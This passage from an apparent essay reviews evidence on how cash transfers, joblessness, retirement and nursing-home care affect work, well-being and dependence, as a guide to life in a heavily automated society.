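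The size of the employment effect is uncertain. An earlier version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* put it at about 2 percentage points. The revised version estimates 2.3 points from surveys alone and 6.6 from employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies, though those reports miss some freelance and gig work. Combining the two sources gives the figure of 4.1. The effect also grew during the trial, then seemed to shrink towards the end, when recipients searched more for jobs.

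*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German pilot in which 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021 and 1,580 did not. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone at the start, and the money raised recipients' household income by 46% to 110%. Social security records showed the same employment rate in both groups, and the pilot is often cited as evidence that people don't withdraw from work at all. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours less a week, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 3% of them seem to have moved to part-time work.

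The German results are closer to the American ones than the headlines suggest. With only 107 recipients, the German researchers could rule out only employment effects larger than about 5 percentage points in either direction, so they could not rule out the American estimate of 4.1. Hours fell by almost the same amount in both countries. According to *Basic Income* (2026), a press release from Susann Fiedler's university, WU Vienna, both the public and academic experts greatly overestimated how far Germans would withdraw from work. By contrast, the American economists whom Vivalt and colleagues surveyed predicted the effect on labour supply fairly well.

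In 2017 and 2018, Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size. They could keep the money if they found a job but were hardly any richer without one, so the trial tested the effect of withdrawing benefits more than the effect of extra income. In *Removing Welfare Traps*, Jouko Verho and colleagues (2022) found no detectable effect on employment in the first year. Kela later reported about six extra days of work per person in the second year, but by then the government had tightened the rules on unemployment benefit, which affected the comparison group more. Participants on housing benefit still lost some of it as they earned, so the trial reduced the disincentive to work but did not remove it. Even so, people who had been out of work for a long time did not quickly take jobs when work paid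 better. Many of them probably had other obstacles, such as poor health or few employers nearby.

Smaller American pilots have multiplied since then. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, they found that the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), by the campaign group Economic Security Project, goes further and concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, but it also counts non-randomised studies and participants' own reports.

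An average like this depends heavily on how much weight the small pilots get. The 122 pilots paid out $481 million to more than 40,000 people, an average of at most about $12,000 each, against $36,000 in the OpenResearch trial. Some pilots ran during the pandemic, when employment was changing sharply for other reasons. Vivalt and colleagues list several smaller or shorter schemes that found no effect on employment, including one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year. A few hundred dollars a month doesn't seem to make people leave their jobs. The OpenResearch result is a better guide to larger sums, but it comes from only one trial, in two places.

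### What they did with the time

Vivalt and colleagues asked participants to fill in 24-hour diaries on a phone app, in 15-minute blocks. Recipients spent about 1.4 hours less a week on paid work and used most of that time for leisure and some for travel and other activities. The diaries ruled out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job hunting and self-improvement. Time spent with friends, with children or alone hardly changed. Before a correction for the number of comparisons, the only shift that stood out was that recipients spent less time with their boss.

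The same people still cared about the future. They had more ideas for businesses and were more willing to take risks, but they were not measurably more likely to start a business. The younger ones may have studied a little more, though the trial could not confirm it. A companion study found no effect on political participation. That matters because in one hopeful account of a caretaker structure, people use their free time to govern. But an hour or two a week is not much time for politics, and nobody had asked the recipients to take part.

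The results in Germany were more encouraging. Bohmann and colleagues found that each week recipients spent 1.3 more hours with friends and slept 1.2 to 2.5 hours more. They saved about a third of the money and gave 7 to 8% of it to family, friends and charities. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, a large effect for a study of this kind, and their sense of purpose by 0.25. Most of the improvement remained 18 months after the payments stopped. In the American trial, well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group.

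Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from control over the money. The German recipients lived alone and decided for themselves how to use it, while the American payment went into households of about three people. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. The researchers add that it probably helped that the Germans kept their jobs, since work provides more than pay. The sample may also have affected the results, since more than two million people applied for the pilot and about half of those in the study favoured a basic income. Their well-being was also self-reported. Still, the gain in purpose is the opposite of what Keynes feared.

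Ireland paid 2,000 artists and arts workers, chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants, €325 a week from August 2022 to February 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). After two years, recipients were spending 11 hours a week more on their creative practice than a comparison group of 996 artists, and 3.5 hours less on other work (Novara Media, *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success*). Overall, the unconditional income led them to work about 7.5 hours a week more. They had also made 3.9 more pieces of work than the comparison group in the previous six months.

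Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money*, report that recipients also earned about €500 a month more from art than the comparison group, earned €280 less from other work and received €100 less in benefits. That left them about €120 a month better off before counting the payment itself. Artists in New York State who received $1,000 a month for 18 months did 3.9 more hours of arts work a week and 2.4 fewer hours of other work than similar artists without the money, according to Common Ground's *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*. That study is weaker evidence because it compared matched groups instead of assigning the payments at random.

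Artists are unusual because they already have something they want to do and can't afford to do enough of. Many recipients were in the same position in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly is running the longest trial of this kind. *Universal Basic Income* (Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) compared villages where every adult was promised about $22.50 a month for twelve years with villages promised the same for two years, villages given a lump sum of about $500 a person, and villages given nothing. About two years in, recipients were working as much as before overall, but they had moved hours from wage labour into their own businesses.

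In the Kenyan villages, people promised twelve years of payments started more businesses than people promised two, although both groups had received the same amount so far. Some people in the twelve-year group pooled their small monthly payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns collecting the pot. This gave them a sum large enough to invest.

The trials suggest that money frees people to pursue projects they already have but does much less to give them new ones. Low-income Americans with an extra hour and a half a week mostly rested, which is reasonable for people with tiring jobs and children at home. It would be wrong to conclude that they would do nothing with forty free hours, and equally rash to assume that everyone has a book to write or a business to start. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts*, a summary of the two-year results, reports that the payment had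 no influence on whether artists took on unpaid work in the arts.

### Lottery prizes and Alaska's dividend

Lottery winners keep their prizes, unlike people in trials, whose payments stop after a few years. Because chance picks the winners among ticket holders, researchers can treat a prize as a randomised gift. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, used Swedish records and found that a prize of a million kronor lowered the winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year. The fall came at once, lasted for years and was similar for men and women, young and old.

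In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) found a stronger response in the United States. They estimated that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given year cut earnings by about 50 cents. At that rate, the woman with 1,000 a month would earn 500 less instead of 160.

Part of the gap comes from how lottery researchers convert a prize into an income. They seldom see what winners spend, so they assume that winners spread the money over the rest of their lives. Vivalt and colleagues point out that their own recipients would have saved about 90% of the cash for after the trial if they had behaved this way, but the recipients spent nearly all of it. Another part may arise because lottery players tend to have higher incomes than people in cash trials. Both the OpenResearch trial and the American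 lottery study found that people with higher incomes cut back on work more. A payment to everyone might therefore reduce work by more than trials among the poor suggest.

Chan and colleagues report that the vast majority of lottery winners keep a job even after large wins, and take this as a sign of how much people value work for reasons other than money. Money still explains some of this, because many prizes would not support a household for life. Another reason to keep working is that a winner's friends and neighbours are still at work on weekdays.

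Alaska comes closer to paying a whole society. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a mix of other states, weighted to resemble it before the dividend began. They found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. The dividend is small ($1,606 in 2019), so a large fall in work would have been surprising.

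Jones and Marinescu suggest another reason why employment held up. When everyone receives money, everyone spends more in local shops and restaurants, and these businesses hire. If so, some Alaskans may have worked less because they had more money, while others found jobs created by their neighbours' spending. Alaska's reassuring result therefore depends on an economy that still needs human workers. In a caretaker structure, machines would make and serve most of what people bought with the extra money, so the spending would do much less to offset any fall in work.

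### Whether dependence passes from parents to children

A society could cope with adults working less and still fail if their children never learned to do anything. Children of people on disability benefit are more likely to claim it themselves, but this proves little by itself, because families also share illnesses, poverty and local job markets. *Family Welfare Cultures* (Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that parents pass on dependence to their children.

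Dahl and colleagues got around the problem by using Norway's appeals system. People refused a disability benefit can appeal, and the case goes to a judge more or less at random. Some judges are stricter than others, so two parents with equally doubtful claims can get different outcomes by luck, and their children can be compared. When the parent won the benefit, an adult child was 6 percentage points more likely to be claiming disability benefit within five years, and 12 points more likely after ten.

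This effect is large and grew with time, but it concerns a benefit that people have to apply for and keep only while they earn little. A son may have learned from his father's case that appeals can succeed and what a medical assessor wants to hear, which would be useless knowledge under a payment that everybody receives automatically. He may also have learned that a life without work is bearable and carries little shame, and that would still matter a great deal. The results also apply to borderline cases, where one judge would say yes and another no, and may not hold for parents who plainly could not work.

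*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee et al., 2017) is often quoted on the other side. It reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six poorer countries and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. But it measured what adults did while they were receiving the money, and the sums were small compared with what a family needed to live on. We can learn little from it about how children turn out if they grow up without seeing anyone work.

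Payments to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina are a better test. The tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and shares the profits among its adult members, whether or not they work. The payments have no end date. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Randall Akee and colleagues, 2010) followed local children from before the casino opened into adulthood. In the poorest households, children whose families received about $4,000 extra a year completed roughly one more year of schooling by age 21 and committed less petty crime as a result. Their parents did not work less.

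Evidence from one Cherokee community and one Norwegian appeals system suggests that the terms of a payment affect what children learn from it. A child whose parent must prove they can't work to get the money sees something different from a child whose parent gets it regardless. This evidence is too narrow to establish how families would behave under a national scheme. In both places, school also still led to jobs, and the Cherokee children who stayed on for another year had a practical reason to do so.

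### What the trials leave untested

All these recipients could go back to work, and most expected to have to. The Texans and Illinoisans knew from the start that their money would stop after three years, so they had reason to keep their careers going. The Kenyan payments last longer but come to less than a dollar a day. No trial has given people enough to live on comfortably for the rest of their lives, as a caretaker structure would. The lottery studies suggest that people would work even less if the income were larger and lasted longer.

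The recipients also lived among people with jobs. Bernhard and colleagues paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, and they warn that the effects of a nationwide scheme are hard to predict. People may find it easier to give up work if their neighbours do too, and a trial that pays one person in each town can't show this effect. The Kenyan trial paid whole villages, but the villagers still had fields to work and customers to serve.

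The participants who stopped working did so by choice. People who lost their jobs to machines would have no such choice, and the same hours of leisure might feel very different to them. People tend to leave this limit out of public debate. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, a summary of a recent discussion of AI and basic income, Mureithi (2026) cites the 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week from the OpenResearch trial against the claim that cash makes people unwilling to work. The figure is fair evidence on that point, but it describes people who could find work, at a time when wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly.

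The trials also did not give recipients much power. Fiedler reports that many German recipients felt they were in a stronger position with their employers because they could afford to leave, but Bernhard and colleagues' data show little sign of this in their terms of employment. Recipients changed jobs no more often than the comparison group. The lowest monthly wage they would accept for a new job was €2,424 after tax, compared with €2,497 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recipients may not have wanted to risk a quarrel with an employer when the payments lasted only three years.

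Participants were in an even weaker position with whoever paid them, since they could not vote to extend the trial or raise the payment. The Irish scheme has since become permanent, but only for 2,000 people at a time, each for three years. Baker reports that more than 10,000 applied and that, by early December 2026, officials had selected 1,247. Officials had also rejected 150 of the 166 appeals from applicants they had ruled ineligible, some of whom complained that the decisions were baffling. The scheme therefore frees artists from depending on an employer only if officials accept that they are artists.

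Alaskans have had more say, because the dividend goes to nearly every voter. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would give.

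## What work gives people besides pay

People in the cash trials could usually go back to work, but almost nobody could in Marienthal, an Austrian village that had depended on a textile factory until it closed in 1929. Two years later, three-quarters of families were living on unemployment payments, and only one in five had a member with a regular job. Incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

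Researchers from Vienna studied the village of Marienthal from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. They gathered records on 478 families, sixty-two life histories and time sheets from eighty people, according to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020). They also handed out clothes, brought in doctors and taught a course in pattern drawing to get to know the residents. In *Marienthal*, first published in 1933, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described people who did less and less with their free time, though they had more of it than ever before.

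### Measuring apathy in Marienthal

The team counted loans from the workers' library, which fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently acquired more books. The serious Social Democratic newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers, despite a special rate of four groschen a copy for the unemployed. A lighter paper from the same party lost only 27%, although it cost ten groschen. Clubs cut their fees to almost nothing, yet the local party lost a third of its members and the athletic club lost half. The cremation society grew, because membership spared a family the cost of a funeral. Weeds covered the paths of the park the villagers had once been proud of, although nearly everyone now had time to look after it.

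Late in the study, someone noticed that the men crossed the main street more slowly than the women. The researchers hid behind a window with a watch and counted how often people stopped. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. The team could time only those who walked far enough without stopping. Most of the women in that group walked at about three miles an hour, and most of the men at about two.

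People filled in time sheets accounting for each hour of a day. One man of 33 got up, woke his sons for school, fetched wood and water, and went out to the field to avoid discussing lunch with his wife. For the next hour he wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around." Other men accounted for a whole hour with an errand that took five minutes. Too little had happened for the men to remember. The researchers did not attribute the gaps to low intelligence, because the men could keep household accounts well, which is harder. When the team sorted the sheets of a hundred men by half-days, 35 had spent the morning idle and 41 the afternoon, not counting those who played cards at the Workmen's Club.

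Jahoda and colleagues thought the drift happened because nothing had to be done by a certain time. A man with one free hour in the evening decides how to use it, but a man with the whole day free can put a job off until after lunch or until tomorrow, and often he never does it. Husbands who used to be punctual now came late to lunch. The women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had meals to cook, children to dress and clothes to mend, and they kept their sense of time. Many of them still wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the money. One woman of 29 said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

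The street scene is limited evidence of what losing work did to the men. Nobody had timed them before the factory closed, so they may always have walked slowly. About sixty people had emigrated, most of them young and probably among the most energetic. The relief rules also discouraged activity, because a man who took casual work while drawing relief could lose his payments for a long time. Neighbours reported each other for this, and the number of reports rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, most of them unfounded. Some idleness in Marienthal was therefore a sensible response to the rules.

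The researchers judged that 23% of families were "unbroken" and still making plans, 70% were resigned, and 7% had sunk into despair or neglect. Resigned families kept their homes clean and cared for their children but expected nothing to change. Some activity came back after the first shock. The theatre club staged four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, though its manager said he had to push people to take part.

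### Jahoda's five benefits and Fryer's objection

Half a century later, Jahoda turned what she had seen into a theory. People take jobs to earn money, but she argued that a job also provides five latent benefits: a structure for the day and week, contact with people outside the family, status, regular activity, and a share in a collective purpose. They are called latent because nobody designed work to supply them. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, explain that she regarded these as deep-seated needs. Hobbies and volunteering could meet them in part, but she thought only employment did so reliably, because people tend to be idle unless something outside themselves makes demands on them.

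She held this view firmly enough to apply it in uncomfortable circumstances. When she went back to Marienthal in late 1933, an authoritarian government that she opposed was pushing the unemployed into a labour service. Christian Fleck's introduction to the book reports that she supported the scheme anyway, because she thought only work of some kind could counter the resignation. (Austria tried a gentler version of the idea in the same place in 2020, with a voluntary job guarantee.)

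The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda had underrated the effects of poverty. In his account, people without money cannot plan or act on their plans, and this frustration causes most of the harm. For example, a man who can't afford the train to Vienna can't keep an appointment there, however well he organises his day.

The findings from Marienthal partly support Fryer. The unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, the resigned 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic 19. A difference of five schillings could determine whether a family had its children's shoes repaired or kept the children at home. Jahoda and colleagues thought they could almost calculate when falling income would push a family into the next group. But neglectful families may have been worse at claiming or keeping the income available to them, so the figures don't prove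 that poverty caused the apathy.

Creed and Macintyre (2001) tested the two theories against each other in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, which surveyed 248 unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of how they felt. Status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, but social contact and activity added nothing measurable.

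Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies and found much the same order. When they considered all six factors together, money had the strongest link with mental health (0.20 on a scale where 0 means no link), followed by collective purpose (0.16), time structure (0.15) and status (0.13). Social contact (0.05) and activity (0.03) had almost no link. Together the six explained only 19% of the differences in mental health between people. These are correlations, and some of the influence could run the other way, since depression may make a person's days feel shapeless.

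*Do workers accumulate resources...* uses German survey data from 1985 to 2012 that follow the same people in and out of work, which avoids one weakness of such comparisons. It found that people had less money, less sense of control over their lives and lower life satisfaction when they were unemployed, but were only slightly lonelier. This is what one would expect if Jahoda and Fryer were both partly right.

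Retired people are harder for Jahoda's theory to explain. Paul and colleagues measured how far each group fell short of employed people, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 a large one.

| | Shortfall among unemployed people | Shortfall among retired people |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Money | 0.73 | no clear gap |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
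| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |

On average, retirees lacked the latent benefits about as much as the unemployed did, and they had even less social contact. Yet most retirees aren't miserable, which suggests that not all five benefits are basic needs. Retirees have an adequate income and a respectable answer when asked what they do. The retirement figures come from only a few studies, and many old people see fewer friends for reasons unrelated to work, such as illness and bereavement. Still, people seem able to do without much activity and company as long as they have money and standing.

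### Why retirement feels different from unemployment

Chan and colleagues, four researchers at Google DeepMind, examined this contrast in their September 2026 review of studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They searched several databases, followed citations, looked for gaps and searched again. The review was therefore not systematic, which would have required fixing the search and the criteria for including studies beforehand. They prioritized studies that follow people over time and natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a factory closure decides who stops working.

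They concluded that three factors largely determine how people fare without work. The first is choice, both in whether they stop working and in how they live afterwards. The second is whether they can get the latent benefits of work somewhere else. The third is whether their society supports people without jobs and doesn't look down on them. This summary is plausible, but nobody has tested the three factors against each other. Retirees differ from the unemployed on all three at once, as well as in age and savings.

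There is strong evidence that losing a job harms people. Factory closures are useful to researchers because everyone loses their job at once, including people who were healthy and good at their work. In a Danish study of closures, the workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. They were more likely to die by suicide, in traffic accidents, or from alcohol-related illnesses. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of this. But money clearly helps. In another study, depression rose almost four times as much after a closure among American workers as among European workers, who had stronger safety nets.

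Some studies find that unemployed people's average mood during the day is about the same as that of employed people, because many people dislike being at work and the unemployed spend more time on leisure. But unemployed people are much less satisfied when they assess their life as a whole. People in a society without work might therefore feel good most of the day and still think their lives were going badly, and a government that measured only mood could miss the problem.

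More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% felt much as they had before, 25% felt worse and then recovered, and 5% felt better, often because they had left a stressful job. It found no group that felt permanently worse, although it included only people who lived at least eight years or so after retiring. Retirees' sense of purpose falls slightly on average, but it often rises among those who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom. Retirement also seems to speed up the loss of memory and other mental abilities.

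Between 20 and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, for example by an employer, bad health or a relative's need for care. They fare worse than people who chose to retire, and in some respects much like the unemployed. The difference remains after researchers adjust for health and income, but those adjustments are never complete, and failing health may make a person feel both unwell and forced to retire. Choice probably matters, but this comparison can't show how much.

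A change of official status can help even when little else changes. A German study found that unemployed people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached pension age and became retired, although their income and daily routine stayed almost the same. Another study, covering countries across Europe, found that depression fell by 23% when people without work passed the early retirement age. Chan and colleagues attribute this to social norms, because a man without a job feels he is failing at something until he reaches the age when he has earned his rest. Some of the improvement may also come from relief at no longer having to look for work or answer to a benefits office.

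If shame causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. A British study found that people without jobs felt less distress if their partner, the other adults in their household, or people of their own sex in the region were also out of work. Jahoda and colleagues had suggested in the 1930s that despair might set in at a higher income where only some people lost their jobs than where unemployment was widespread.

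This is partly good news for a society in which hardly anyone works. Unemployment in Marienthal was about as widely shared as it can be in a village, yet people still had empty hours and the park was overgrown. Being unemployed alongside others may take away the shame without giving people anything to do. The transition is also a problem, because a society that automates gradually will go through years when some people have jobs and their neighbours don't.

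Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their evidence comes from industrial societies where adults are expected to work. They also left out basic income trials, people who save hard to retire in their thirties or forties, and poorer countries with long experience of mass joblessness. Those countries might be the most informative, because whole communities there have had decades to develop customs for life without steady employment.

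### Volunteering, hobbies and television

Older people who volunteer tend to have a stronger sense of purpose, greater life satisfaction and better physical and mental health. According to Chan and colleagues, studies find benefits from about one hour a week, with little further gain beyond two. People seem to benefit more if they do several kinds of volunteering and feel appreciated. Formal volunteering, with a role and a rota, is most like a job because other people expect the volunteer to turn up. Hobbies, especially active ones, are linked to lower depression and slower physical decline. Looking after grandchildren now and then is linked to better mental health, while being their main carer is often linked to worse mental health.

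Nobody has shown that volunteering for one or two hours a week would benefit everyone, or that it could replace a job. Volunteers who do that much are contented, but healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer in the first place, and people who fall ill tend to stop. Chan and colleagues do not separate trials from studies that compare volunteers with everyone else. One of the reviews they cite, by Jenkinson and colleagues in 2013, did separate them. Studies that followed volunteers over time found less depression, greater life satisfaction and a lower risk of death, but the few trials that assigned people to volunteer did not confirm the benefits for wellbeing.

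It also describes people who have mostly finished a career. A retired teacher who helps at a library for two hours already has a pension, a circle of former colleagues and a settled idea of who she is. The same two hours might do much less for a man of 25 who has never had a job.

When adults of working age work less, they usually spend more of the freed time on rest and housework than on clubs and causes. *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), by Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis, used American time diaries from before and during the recession of 2008. It found that about half of the lost working hours went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and around 30% to housework and other home chores. People also spent somewhat more time on childcare, education and their health, but only 2 to 6% of the lost hours went to looking for a job. Similarly, people in the OpenResearch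 trial who worked a little less mostly rested.

Most of those Americans expected to work again, so they had little reason to build a new life around their free time. Men who have left the labour market altogether are also an imperfect guide to life without work, because many are ill. The economist Alan Krueger found in 2017 that nearly half of American men aged 25 to 54 who were neither working nor looking for work took pain medication every day. Poor health, more than free time, may explain why they spend long hours in front of a screen.

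### Whether people ought to want work

In a recent American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents thought that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Catholic social teaching has one of the most developed versions of this view. John Paul II argued in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that people become more fully human through work, and that its value comes mainly from the person who does it rather than from what it produces. If so, a carpenter's work keeps its value even when a machine makes a better chair, and a society wrongs him if it leaves him with no work to do.

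The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on the human person in the time of AI, connects to the same tradition through its date. The Pope signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on the condition of workers that began modern Catholic teaching on labour.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, argues that work is bad for most people and getting worse. He says employers have too much power over their staff, jobs are insecure, rewards are unfair, and work takes over people's evenings as well as their days. He thinks workers can't escape these problems by changing employers, because the problems come from how the labour market operates. He concludes that people should welcome automation and prepare for life without work.

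Danaher and John Paul II disagree less than they appear to, because they define work differently. Danaher means activity people do for pay or in the hope of being paid. John Paul II included almost any purposeful human activity, paid or not. A father at home with a baby is working in John Paul II's sense but not in Danaher's, and both men could approve of a society in which he had more time to care for the child.

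The evidence doesn't clearly favour either view. In the studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, 85 to 89% of lottery winners kept their jobs, even in an American sample whose average prize was $7.2 million. This counts against the idea that people work only because they must. But winners were more likely to stay if they found their jobs rewarding, and Swedish winners often used the money to take unpaid leave or cut their hours. Some retirees also gain a sense of purpose when they leave hard jobs. Together, these findings suggest that people value particular kinds of work on terms they can control.

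The deeper disagreement is over whether an activity has to be useful to anyone. Danaher would prefer a future in which people devote themselves to games, broadly defined to include sport, crafts and other pursuits whose goals they set themselves. Games can provide four of Jahoda's five benefits fairly easily. A chess league, for example, has a calendar, opponents, rankings and plenty to do. The fifth benefit, collective purpose, is harder to provide, at least if it means contributing something that other people need. In the analysis by Paul and colleagues, collective purpose was also the latent benefit most strongly linked to mental health, although their studies did not test whether a team's pursuit of a trophy would serve as well as a hospital's work.

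Danaher draws on *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need and people have nothing left to do but play. Suits was less sure than Danaher that they would be content. Near the end, his hero has a vision of people there who build houses and pursue science to feel useful. When they realise that these too are only games, they decide that their lives are hardly worth living.

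## How help can make people passive

Nursing-home residents have empty days, as the unemployed of Marienthal did, but they get a great deal of help, while the unemployed got very little. This makes the nursing home the closest existing thing to a caretaker structure. Staff cook, clean, wash people and decide when they get up. Most residents produce nothing for anyone else, and many could not in practice leave or change the routine. The comparison is limited because people enter these homes already ill or frail, the carers are human, and relatives and inspectors can step in from outside. It is still useful because researchers have stood in the bedrooms and recorded what happens when one person helps another.

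### Morning care

The psychologist Margret Baltes spent much of her career studying dependence in old age. For *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, published in 1980, she and two colleagues placed four observers on one ward for an hour each morning over 11 days. They recorded what 48 residents did for themselves while washing and dressing, and how six staff members responded. Residents acted independently more often than dependently. Staff usually did not respond when residents did things for themselves, but they almost always helped residents who acted dependently.

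Suppose a woman can still button her blouse, slowly. On Monday she does it herself, and the aide, who has seven other people to get to breakfast, makes the next bed. On Tuesday her fingers are stiff and she waits. The aide comes over, does the buttons and chats to her. For someone with few visitors, that may be the best part of the morning. Behavioural psychologists would say the company reinforces waiting, meaning it makes her more likely to wait again, while nothing reinforces buttoning. A month later she waits most mornings. The aides now think she needs dressing, and they start on the buttons before she can try. Her fingers get less practice, and in time she does need dressing.

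Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl called the staff's part in this a dependency-support script. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* points out that such treatment can create needs a resident did not have. Staff can do this without intending to, since dressing a resident is quicker than waiting for her to dress herself.

Staff on other wards went further than ignoring independence, and were more likely to take over than to encourage a resident after she did something for herself. *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) reports this from observations of 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days.

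Baltes and other colleagues then observed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. They report in *On the social ecology of dependence and independence* that people again consistently supported dependent self-care and did not respond to independent self-care. But residents behaved much the same on each occasion, and the pattern was similar for newcomers and long-stay residents. If staff were steadily training people to be dependent, long-stay residents should have been more dependent. Perhaps residents become dependent in their first few weeks, or the most dependent had died. Residents may also have had their own reasons to keep dressing themselves, as Barton and colleagues suspected. These studies show that staff reward dependence, but not that the rewards made anyone passive.

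Training programmes give better evidence of cause. In 1994 Baltes, Neumann and Zank reported that when they taught staff to support independence, residents did more for themselves. One way to support independence is to start with the smallest useful prompt, such as a word or a gesture, and give more help only if the person needs it. In *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* (2025), Hanniffy and Kelly taught this method for dementia care, but to only three members of staff.

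The habit Baltes studied persists. Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *THE SUPPORT OF AUTONOMY FOR NURSING HOME RESIDENTS WITH DEMENTIA*, observed 55 residents on eight Dutch wards and found that staff took over tasks regardless of each person's ability to choose. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, interviewed 12 assistants in Hunan, China. They described uneven training and care plans that made little use of assessments. They also described how residents' own willingness and expectations of care affected how much residents took part.

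### The houseplant experiment

If help makes nursing home residents passive, giving them more to decide might make them livelier. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested this at a home in Connecticut and reported the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could make various choices, and each looked after a plant. She stressed to residents on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered these residents' plants.

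Three weeks later, people on the fourth floor had improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being than those on the second. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, lists average happiness scores that rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The two floors had different scores at the start, and the scores cover only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51%.

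Langer and Rodin assigned a whole floor to each treatment so that neighbours would not compare what they had been told. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, objects that one floor may have had fitter residents, more sunshine or kinder staff. With only one floor per treatment, no calculation can separate the effect of the message from the effect of the floor.

The experiment became famous because of its follow-up. Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer reported that nurses still rated the fourth-floor group more highly, and that 7 of its 47 residents had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the other floor. They gave the difference in deaths a z-score of 3.14, which means that chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 600 tries. They later corrected the score to 1.73, or about once in 12 tries, called the result "only marginally significant" and advised a more cautious interpretation.

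Few people noticed the correction. The psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* in McKnight's. Coyne thinks any effect on deaths was probably spurious. The deaths are compatible with no effect, but 91 people are too few to rule out a large benefit, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. Later tests have not always been larger. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* used a similar message with 14 residents in each group.

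### What happened when the visits stopped

Richard Schulz assigned people to groups more carefully in a 1976 experiment with about forty residents of a retirement home. College students visited three of the four groups over two months. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. The second group knew the timetable but could not change it, the third received surprise visits, and the fourth received none.

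Residents who set the timetable for visits were healthier and more active afterwards than those who had surprise visits or none. But residents who knew the timetable but did not set it did equally well. The experiment therefore does not prove that control matters, because the benefit may have come from having something to look forward to.

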